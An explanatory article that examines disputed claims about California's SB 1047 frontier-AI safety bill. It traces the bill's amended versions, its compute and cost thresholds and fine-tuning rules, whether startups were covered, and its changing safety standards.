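# Disputed and inaccurate claims about what California's SB 1047 would do

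## The bill and its twelve versions

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It was meant to reduce the risk of a model causing, or helping someone cause, a "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophes such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February and both houses passed it in August, but it never became law.

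People argued about what the bill would do at least as much as about whether it was a good idea. Opponents said it would jail developers, ban open-source AI, burden startups and drive companies out of the state. Supporters also overstated some claims. Many of these claims depend on the wording of a single clause, and the legislature revised the text ten times between introduction and passage, so a statement that is accurate for the April text can be wrong about the August one.

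### What developers would have had to do

The bill's main duties applied to the developer of a "covered model", a model whose training used more than a set amount of computation and, in later versions, cost more than a set sum. The outline below follows the enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024).

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, make sure it could carry out a "full shutdown" (stopping the model's training and operation), and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, the bill's central requirement, had to set out the developer's precautions, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The testing procedure also had to address the risk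 that someone would modify the model after training. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

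The remaining duties were ongoing. From 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the state Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Theft of the model's parameters counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

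The Attorney General could enforce all this through civil suits. The bill also protected employees who reported violations and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funded it.

### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. The bill's best-known threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The bill counted a group of machines as a "computing cluster" if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second.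 A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

The bill used training compute as a proxy for capability. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, includes Wiener's argument that average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models of the time had used only about 10^25 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

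Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data, can change the model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the original effort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It also cites OpenAI's guidance that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which committee staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, the first noticeable change takes about one 65-millionth as much text as the original training. A bill that regulates developers therefore has to specify whether the company that trained the original or the person who changed it is responsible for the altered copy.

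That problem is greatest with open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Most people in the debate called this "open source". A developer can withdraw a model kept on its own servers at any time, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Clauses about shutdown and altered copies therefore worried open-source developers most.

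### How a California bill changes

The legislator who introduces a California bill is its author. The bill goes through committees and a vote of the full house in the first house, then through the same steps in the second. The author can submit amendments before a hearing, a committee can pass the bill on condition that the text changes, and the full house can amend it on the floor. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists ten revisions of SB 1047, of which four came from the author, five from committees and one from the Assembly floor. When the second house has changed a bill, the first must agree to the changes. The Senate passed an earlier text of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May and accepted the Assembly's version by 30 to 9 on 29 August.

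After each revision, the state republishes the whole bill as the official text, with deleted words struck through beside the new ones. If a copy loses the formatting, the deleted and new words run together, and a careless reader can easily quote wording that the legislature had already removed. Publication also lags behind approval. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which handles bills that cost the state money, approved its amendments on 15 August, and the new text came out on 19 August.

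Before a hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that explains the bill and existing law, lists the bill's supporters and opponents, quotes their arguments, and often proposes amendments. Some analyses describe wording that has not yet been published. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June, its analysis covered the text "as proposed to be amended", which the state published two days later. Wiener accepted those amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript on CalMatters, a news site that covers state government.

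### The versions in order

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions: the bill as introduced, ten amended texts and the enrolled text. The bill was introduced on 7 February as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The central concept in that first text was the "positive safety determination", which a developer made by concluding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a "hazardous capability". This was the bill's early term for the ability to be used to cause catastrophic harm. A developer who made and certified this determination was exempt from most of the other duties.

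Some revisions only tidied the drafting. The 8 April text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), dropped the words "in 2024" from the main compute threshold. Senate staff explained that earlier amendments should have removed them. The 16 April text, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), made a more substantive change. It renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so that a developer "may" rather than "shall" consider before training whether its model qualified. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that, under the author's amendments of 5 June, the shutdown requirement no longer covered models offered under a licence open to anyone.

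The exemption stayed in the bill until 20 June, when the privacy committee's amendments removed it. From then on, no developer of a covered model could avoid the duties by certifying that it was exempt.

| Text in print | Source of the change | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced by Wiener | Creates the duties, the positive safety determination and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division |
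| 20 March | Author | Renames the act; adds protection for developers who err in good faith in the pre-training determination |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | New definition of an AI model; "in 2024" leaves the compute threshold |
| 16 April | Author | Positive safety determination becomes an optional limited duty exemption; annual certification now under penalty of perjury |
| 30 April | Author | Revisions before the Senate Appropriations hearing; the exemption stays |
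| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | Revisions before the Senate floor vote; the exemption stays |
| 5 June | Author | Limits the shutdown duty for openly licensed models; clarifies the civil penalty |
| 20 June | Assembly privacy committee | Removes the exemption; adds a Board of Frontier Models and, from 2028, outside audits |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Rewrites enforcement and two of the critical harms; widens whistleblower protection |
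| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | First part of the August rewrite, complete in the 22 August text |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Frontier Model Division and perjury clause now gone; "reasonable care" has replaced "reasonable assurance" |
| 3 September | Enrolled | Same provisions as 22 August, with clerical corrections |

The 3 July text was the current version for almost seven weeks, and many of the best-known claims about the bill date from that period. It differs from the enrolled text in ways that matter for nearly every dispute. Under the July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers would have answered to the Frontier Model Division, which would have received their protocols, certifications and incident reports, issued guidance and charged fees. The protocol had to provide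 "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August the legislature replaced that standard with "reasonable care", a familiar idea from negligence law, and changed the bill so that developers would send the paperwork to the Attorney General.

The August rewrite also dropped a rule that developers selling access to covered models must publish uniform prices. But it made some requirements stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish their protocols in redacted form, whereas the July text only required them to file a copy with the state.

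### Who argued over it

In California a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. SB 1047 had three:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit, which in 2023 had organised a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
- Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy, and its case for the bill stressed how few companies control cloud computing and large models.
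- Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, led a coalition of industry associations against the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the safety duties but praised CalCompute. Other prominent opponents were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups.

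The legislature's committee staff also began correcting claims about the bill early. In their analysis for the April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the business coalition's reading of the pre-training determination and then contradicted it. By June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were writing that the bill had "generated a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception." They denied that it would create a licensing regime, ban AI above a compute threshold or impose exorbitant costs on startups.

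Those remarks show that the dispute over facts had become official by the middle of June, but they do not settle it. The staff were defending a text that contained their own committee's amendments, and they described its duties as "the bare minimum" Californians should expect. They also understated the shutdown requirement, writing that developers needed a shutdown capability only for models they themselves controlled. The definition of full shutdown in the same document listed "a covered model" without that limit. That part of the definition did not include the words "controlled by a developer" until August.

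Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he cited concerns about which models it covered.

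## Whether the bill covered startups and academics

SB 1047 never exempted startups, universities or small companies. Whether the bill covered one of them depended on the size of the models that organization trained, and therefore on the definition of "covered model", which the legislature rewrote three times. From 5 June 2024, a newly trained model counted only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing power cost more than $100 million. No model at the time was that large. Critics had a better case before that date, and one gap in the definition remained until August.

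### How the definition changed

Until June, the bill could cover a model in two ways. The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP "in 2024" on the benchmarks (standard tests) that developers commonly use to compare leading models.

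The benchmark clause fixed the standard at what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024, while better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less computing every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that pace held, matching a 10^26 model of 2024 would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and 4.6 × 10^23 in 2027. At $2 an hour per chip, the price used in the calculation below, the 2027 model would cost about $640,000 to train, which a small company or some university laboratories could afford. The estimate came out after the debate was over, but people could see in early 2024, without knowing the exact rate, that the clause would reach smaller developers over time.

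Supporters could point to the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who favoured the bill, argued that a developer whose model trailed the leading ones only had to say so. The April text allowed a developer to claim the exemption if its model scored lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that was already exempt, and had no greater general capability. That would have helped a small developer only after another developer had certified a stronger model as safe. The text also allowed comparison with a model outside the bill's scope, but this was of little use because a model covered only because of the benchmark clause would normally outperform such models. Even a successful claim required the developer to file a certification with the state under penalty of perjury. Early critics were therefore right that the bill could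 eventually impose direct duties on small developers, though for many of them the duty might have been light.

The early definition of "developer" was also loose, covering anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but not an "application developer using sourced models" or an end user. This excluded a startup that built a product on someone else's model. The text did not define "application developer", so it was less clear whether a startup that altered the model's weights was excluded too. Most duties applied only to models that were not derivatives of another. The duty to re-evaluate safeguards periodically lacked that limit in the 8 April text, but the 5 June text added it.

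The June text deleted the benchmark clause and covered only models that exceeded both the compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. Only computing power counted toward the cost, valued at average market prices for cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Salaries, data and failed experiments did not count, and a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount still had to use the market price. The $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

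Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the price test was added because a threshold that counted only operations would have caught smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Thezvi regretted the change because it meant the definition would loosen rather than tighten as the technology improved. He thought the price test settled the argument about small developers, and told anyone who spent much less than $100 million on a single model that "this law literally does not apply to you".

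Two weeks later, the privacy committee's amendments partly undid that simplicity. Under the early texts, the original developer remained responsible for a model however much someone else altered it, which Brookings counts among the bill's real problems. The 5 June text had set a limit at 25 per cent of the original training compute. The 20 June text replaced that share with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP and classed any covered model fine-tuned with at least that much compute as a new covered model. Fine-tuned models had no minimum cost for coverage until the legislature added one of $10 million in August.

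| Text in print | Training a new model | Fine-tuning a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 4 June | More than 10^26 FLOP, or performance similar to that of a 10^26 model of 2024 | No separate route |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | No separate route, but above 25 per cent of the original compute the result was no longer a derivative |
| 20 June and 3 July | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at any cost |
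| August and enrolled | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |

In the last two rows, a state agency could change the compute thresholds from 2027 but not the dollar amounts.

### What the thresholds cost

The dollar floors excluded a model only if computing was cheap enough. A leading training chip of 2024, such as Nvidia's H100, could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Large training runs achieved roughly 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69.4 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 20.8 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million at the same price.

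| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | $63 million |
| $2.00 | $139 million | $42 million |
| $1.44 | $100 million | $30 million |
| $1.00 | $69 million | $21 million |
| $0.48 | $33 million | $10 million |

At $2 an hour, the $100 million floor excluded no models beyond those the compute threshold already excluded. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the floor would begin to exclude models just above 10^26 FLOP. At $1 an hour, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered.

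Thezvi cites rough figures from the time by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that fall on both sides of the $100 million threshold. Clark put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip. The lower figure corresponds to about $1 an hour in the table. At that price, the June amendment had already exempted some models larger than 10^26 FLOP. Thezvi expected the market price of that much computing to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024.

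The new $10 million floor on fine-tuning did not change who was covered in August 2024, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost more than $10 million at any compute price above 48 cents an hour. The floor protected against later changes to the compute threshold for fine-tuning, which the state could have lowered from 2027. At $2 an hour, the floor would still have excluded any fine-tuning run below about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

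### Andreessen Horowitz's letter

The most detailed case that the bill covered startups is a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024 from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. The firm was replying to a 1 July letter in which Wiener called its public statements misleading and wrote that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. When the firm wrote, the current text of the bill was the July version, which set no minimum cost for a model to be covered through fine-tuning.

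Andreessen Horowitz replied that Wiener was wrong because "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". Under the bill's text at the time, the firm was right that no dollar figure applied to fine-tuning, and Wiener's $100 million was inaccurate there. But the phrase wrongly suggests that cheap fine-tuning would count. The threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about $42 million of computing at $2 an hour, and the model being fine-tuned had to be a covered model that had cost more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the compute threshold in its next paragraph, for a different purpose.

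Brookings lists the "regardless of training costs" sentence in Andreessen Horowitz's letter as a misrepresentation and attributes it to a misreading of the word "developer". That is unfair to the firm, because Brookings published on 27 September and described a bill with a $10 million floor, which did not exist when the firm wrote its letter. The letter does misread "developer", but two sentences later.

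The firm noted there that the category of "covered model derivatives" had no compute or cost threshold, since it included copies with any modification unrelated to fine-tuning, and concluded that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. The premise is accurate, but the conclusion is false, because the definition of a developer determined who had to answer for a derivative. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gives the wording the committee had adopted, which defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough computing power to pass the threshold. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software, or fine-tuned it lightly, created a derivative without becoming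 a developer, and the company that had trained the original remained responsible for the derivative.

This was the letter's most serious error, because it turned a rule that placed the burden on the largest companies into one that placed it on their customers. The relevant definition stood in the same section of the bill as the clause the firm quoted. The August amendments made the point harder to miss. In the enrolled text from the California Legislature, a fine-tuner had to exceed the stated amounts of both computing power and cost. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained another clarification. Someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had, so only the fine-tuning that a person did themselves would count towards the threshold. (A slip in the final definition of derivatives confused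 the status of lightly fine-tuned copies, but it did not make the people who produced them developers.)

Andreessen Horowitz also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" it. It cited the many startups, including several in its own portfolio, that had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill counted only the market price of the computing used to train one model, while a funding round may also have to cover staff, data, experiments, other models and serving customers. A startup could spend $300 million on six models and have none above the threshold. To be covered, a model also had to use more than 10^26 FLOP in training, however much it cost.

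The letter's own figures count against the claim. Andreessen Horowitz cited a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, and named three models it believed had used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, on estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice that threshold. Undisclosed models might have added to the list, but early-stage startups could hardly have routinely exceeded $100 million.

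If a startup raised enough money to train a covered model, the bill would give it the same duties as Google. The bill did not adjust those duties for a company's revenue, staff or age, and a young company with one enormous model would have fewer lawyers to help meet them. Andreessen Horowitz also made this argument, and it is valid for the handful of startups that aimed to compete at the frontier.

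The letter cited those three models as evidence that coverage would spread, mistakenly counting them as exceeding the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold applied to additional computing spent on a model that was already covered. All three were new models, to which the 10^26 threshold applied, and none would have been covered. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Epoch AI's estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. Based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the firm called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. It compared the thresholds with 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone.

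That comparison fits a threshold that counts only operations. Y Combinator raised a similar objection in an open letter signed by more than 140 companies. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that they warned specific metrics could quickly become arbitrary as developers released new models. The dollar floor resolved this problem for new models, however. If chips became cheap enough for a startup to buy 10^26 FLOP for $20 million, its model would not be covered. The objection was sound for fine-tuning until August, because the July text set no dollar floor for it and falling prices would eventually have let an ordinary company afford 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

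The bill restricted how the Frontier Model Division could revise the thresholds from 2027, although Andreessen Horowitz, in its letter's last argument on scope, wrote that the bill set "no requirements or guardrails" on the process. The Division had to act by regulation. Its updates had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. It also had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. It could not change the $100 million floor.

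None of these requirements set a lower limit for fine-tuning, however. The committee doubted in its own analysis that an original developer could vouch for a model after additional training nearly a third as large as the original, when a tiny amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. If the Division had shared this concern, it could have lowered the threshold and made more fine-tuners into developers. The firm's worry was therefore reasonable for fine-tuned models, though overstated for new ones. Calvin stressed that the $10 million floor was permanent and that no government agency could change it, and the same was true of the $100 million floor in the final text. The legal blog Inside Global Tech also concluded that the agency that took over the job in August could adjust the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose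 New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) still described "covered model" as a term that "shifts over time", which supports the firm's complaint about uncertainty, if not its prediction about startups.

Wiener's general answer to such arguments, quoted by MultiState after the 5 June amendments, was that the bill focused on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models". That was a fair description of every version from June onwards, but a less accurate one of the benchmark clause he had just removed.

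### Academics, "budding coders" and companies that build on others' models

According to Brookings, potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was that it directly applied to small businesses, startups and academics. The best-known example comes from Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who publicly opposed the bill after the June amendments. She said it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model". Brookings also quotes the Chamber of Progress, which said the bill exposed "new model developers" to severe penalties while demanding a large upfront investment.

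Li's claim is wrong as a statement about legal duties under any version of the bill in print when she made it. By a rough calculation, a budding coder would have been far below the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If a startup fine-tuned a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on a billion tokens, it would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP and spend about $3,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. To reach the threshold, it would need more than 12 trillion tokens, close to the leaked figure for GPT-4's original training.

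The Chamber of Progress's statement is harder to fault, because a company training a new frontier model would have faced the duties, though most new model developers would not. The committee's analysis reproduces the Chamber's earlier, more specific argument from June, that the bill favoured the largest existing models and their derivatives and would lead to fewer independent models from newcomers. This argument depends on a newcomer being large enough to be covered, because below the thresholds a company that trained its own model would have had no more duties than one that adapted somebody else's.

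The bill gave academics no special status. The enrolled version defined a "person" as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization", so a private university would have been a developer if it had trained a covered model. A public university, as part of the state, arguably would not. In practice, neither could have afforded $100 million of computing for one model. Before June, however, the benchmark clause could eventually have covered a well-funded academic project.

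The bill's requirement that computing-cluster operators identify certain customers would not have applied to ordinary startups either. To be covered, a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 chips of the kind in the calculation above, or fewer if its capacity were measured using faster, less precise arithmetic.

The bill might have harmed small companies indirectly, even those with no duties under it, through the way their suppliers responded. Because the original developer would have stayed responsible for lightly modified copies of its model, it would have had a reason to restrict who could fine-tune the model and on what terms, or not to publish the weights at all. This was the centre of the dispute over open-source releases. Until 20 June, the bill explicitly required the original developer to "provide reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models", so a startup building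 on a covered model could have expected conditions in its licence. Andreessen Horowitz added that businesses relying on a covered model might suddenly lose access if the Attorney General obtained an order to shut it down. Large developers could also have passed on the cost of compliance in their prices.

These effects were plausible, and the reply that the bill exempted startups does not address them. But opponents did not show how large the effects would be. The California Chamber of Commerce, for instance, told the committee in June that it remained concerned about the impact on startups, in a passage with no estimate of its size. Li could have defensibly predicted that young programmers would have fewer good open models to work with. Instead, she described a duty to foresee misuse, and that duty fell on the companies whose models those programmers used.

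### Training compute since 2024

In 2024, both sides assumed that many leading models would soon pass 10^26 FLOP. Supporters expected the bill to cover the most powerful systems, and opponents expected it to eventually cover everyone else too. Thezvi wrote that the biggest models would "no doubt" soon use far more compute than $100 million could buy.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that complicates both forecasts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many "used considerably less". The post also notes a clarification that the figure includes the training that follows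 a model's initial run.

Which models have passed 10^26 FLOP is harder to establish, because laboratories usually keep the figure secret from competitors. Anthropic said only that "most" Claude models were below the line, so some may be above it. In a reply to the LessWrong post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov made an informed outsider's guess that the Mythos and Fable models might be above it, that Opus 5.5 probably was, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below. Other companies may well have trained more models above 10^26 FLOP than Anthropic has. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than that of its peers.

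Andreessen Horowitz called it virtually certain that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. More than two years later, Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, was still training most of its models below the main threshold. A startup using less compute would have been even further from the bill's duties. Contrary to the firm's prediction, growth in training compute did not bring smaller companies under the bill's thresholds, because much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms.

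Supporters' forecast was not much more accurate. They had presented SB 1047 as a law for the most powerful models, but its final definition would have excluded some of the most powerful models of 2026. Anthropic would probably have had duties for its largest models but not for others that were also at the frontier when released. McCandlish made a similar point about current policy, writing that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP can miss highly capable models. Committee staff had anticipated this problem in June 2024, when they wrote that a model of 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause a critical harm and that the definition would then need updating.

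The benchmark clause that the legislature deleted on 5 June would have covered these models, because it measured performance. By 2026 it would also have covered models from much smaller developers that had reached the 2024 standard cheaply. Deleting the clause kept the bill from covering too many developers, but it also meant that the bill would have missed some of the most capable models.

The agency's power to revise the thresholds from 2027 would have corrected this only in part. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers' models be 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, that much computing costs about $14 million, so SB 1047's $100 million floor would have excluded such a model whatever compute threshold the agency chose. In SB 53, the state's 2025 bill on frontier AI, lawmakers combined a compute threshold with a test of the developer's annual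 revenue, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to the committee, a later amendment raised it to $500 million. A revenue test exempts a small company even when its model is powerful, and still covers a large company whose training has become cheap.

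## Whether developers had to prove a model safe or ask permission

No version of SB 1047 required developers to prove that a model was safe or to get a state permit to train or release one. Critics who said it did were often describing the limited duty exemption, which excused a developer from most of the bill's duties and, until June 2024, required something close to proof of safety. Developers could train a covered model without the exemption. The claim about permits is closer to true of the 20 June text, which from 2028 would have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

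### Claims about proof

The complaint dates from the bill's first hearing. On 5 April CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported the Chamber's objection that the certainty needed for a positive safety determination was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The same month Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that making such a determination "appears effectively impossible". R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which addresses the 5 June text, complained to Wiener that, to use the exemption, a developer would have to "guarantee" before training that nobody could put its model to harmful use.

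These early complaints were about one clause, but over the summer critics applied the same language to the whole bill. According to Brookings, critics often said developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of their model would cause catastrophe. Brookings quotes a letter in which Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". The bill required reasonable assurance when the letter came out, which dates it to between 5 June and the August amendments. On 8 August Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, objected to "certifying specific outcomes that will be difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". Eight Californian members of Congress used nearly the same words in a letter to Newsom, which R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* quoted on 27 August.

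Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* (2024) that many leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would do what the bill required. That is good evidence that the laboratories thought the testing was feasible, but it does not show that they could vouch for the results.

Brookings includes the words "every possible use" in its version of this common claim. Fei-Fei Li also used them in her remark about budding coders, but her complaint was about liability rather than having to prove a model safe. In a commentary for *Fortune* on 6 August, Li (2024) wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone misused a model, and that no developer could fully foresee such misuse. She was right about the second point, but misuse alone would not have made a developer liable under the bill.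 The developer also had to have broken one of its duties, and the safety duties concerned only critical harms.

The bill's defenders sometimes used the same vocabulary. In its June analysis, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of copies fine-tuned below the threshold, though the text they were analysing required no guarantee. This suggests that some critics who used the word were imprecise rather than dishonest.

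### What each standard demanded

| Text in print | Standard | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 4 June | Reasonably exclude the possibility | To claim the exemption: that the model had no hazardous capability and could not come close to having one |
| 5 June | Reasonable assurance | To claim the exemption: that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one |
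| 20 June and 3 July | Reasonable assurance | In every safety protocol: that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| August and enrolled | Reasonable care | That the developer took sensible precautions against producing such a model |

The bill did not define "reasonably exclude the possibility". "Reasonably" meant that a developer needed good grounds rather than certainty, but it still had to exclude even the possibility of a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's 8 April text made this harder by also requiring the developer to rule out that the model "may come close" to such a capability, leave a reasonable margin for safety, and allow for changes made after training. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. Chamber of Progress quoted that last clause accurately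 in April, and it is the best support for the claim that developers could not make the determination.

On 5 June the legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The term is used in financial auditing to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. Thezvi thought the bill had probably meant this all along and the new definition only removed the doubt. Mozilla called the definition open-ended and asked the legislature to consult developers on a fuller one. The request was fair, because the definition let developers stop short of practical certainty without specifying how far short.

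The 20 June text kept the standard but applied it to risk instead of capability. A developer had to show that its model lacked a dangerous ability to claim the old exemption. Under the new wording, a model that could help someone build a weapon might still satisfy the bill if the developer's safeguards made that outcome unlikely enough.

Reasonable care, the August standard, comes from the law of negligence, where a court asks whether the defendant took the precautions a sensible person would have taken in its position. The California Legislature's enrolled text listed four considerations for judging this, all "relevant but not conclusive":

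- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

Brookings concludes that "reasonable assurance" probably required more confidence in a model's safety than "reasonable care", which had centuries of precedent. Replacing the first standard with the second therefore probably made the bill less strict and more predictable.

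Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, finds no dangerous ability, and estimates a 1 per cent chance that its tests missed one. No version of the bill set a numerical limit, but under the pre-June version a cautious lawyer might have advised that the developer could not claim the exemption because it had not excluded the possibility of a dangerous ability. The reasonable assurance standard would have left more room for that doubt. Under reasonable care, a court would mainly have considered whether the tests and safeguards were good enough, given what comparable developers did. The pre-June standard therefore gave critics more support than the other two, although it governed an exemption and not permission to train.

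Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized even the last standard. In a comment published in September with an *Open Letter* from Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and more than 200 others, he wrote that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable. He predicted that they would copy one another's safety practices because doing something new would be legally riskier. His prediction has some basis in the third consideration, which compared a developer with its peers. But that consideration also allowed a court to credit a developer for having a better protocol than its peers. The uncertainty he described exists wherever negligence law applies, and according to Brookings, negligence law already applied to AI development.

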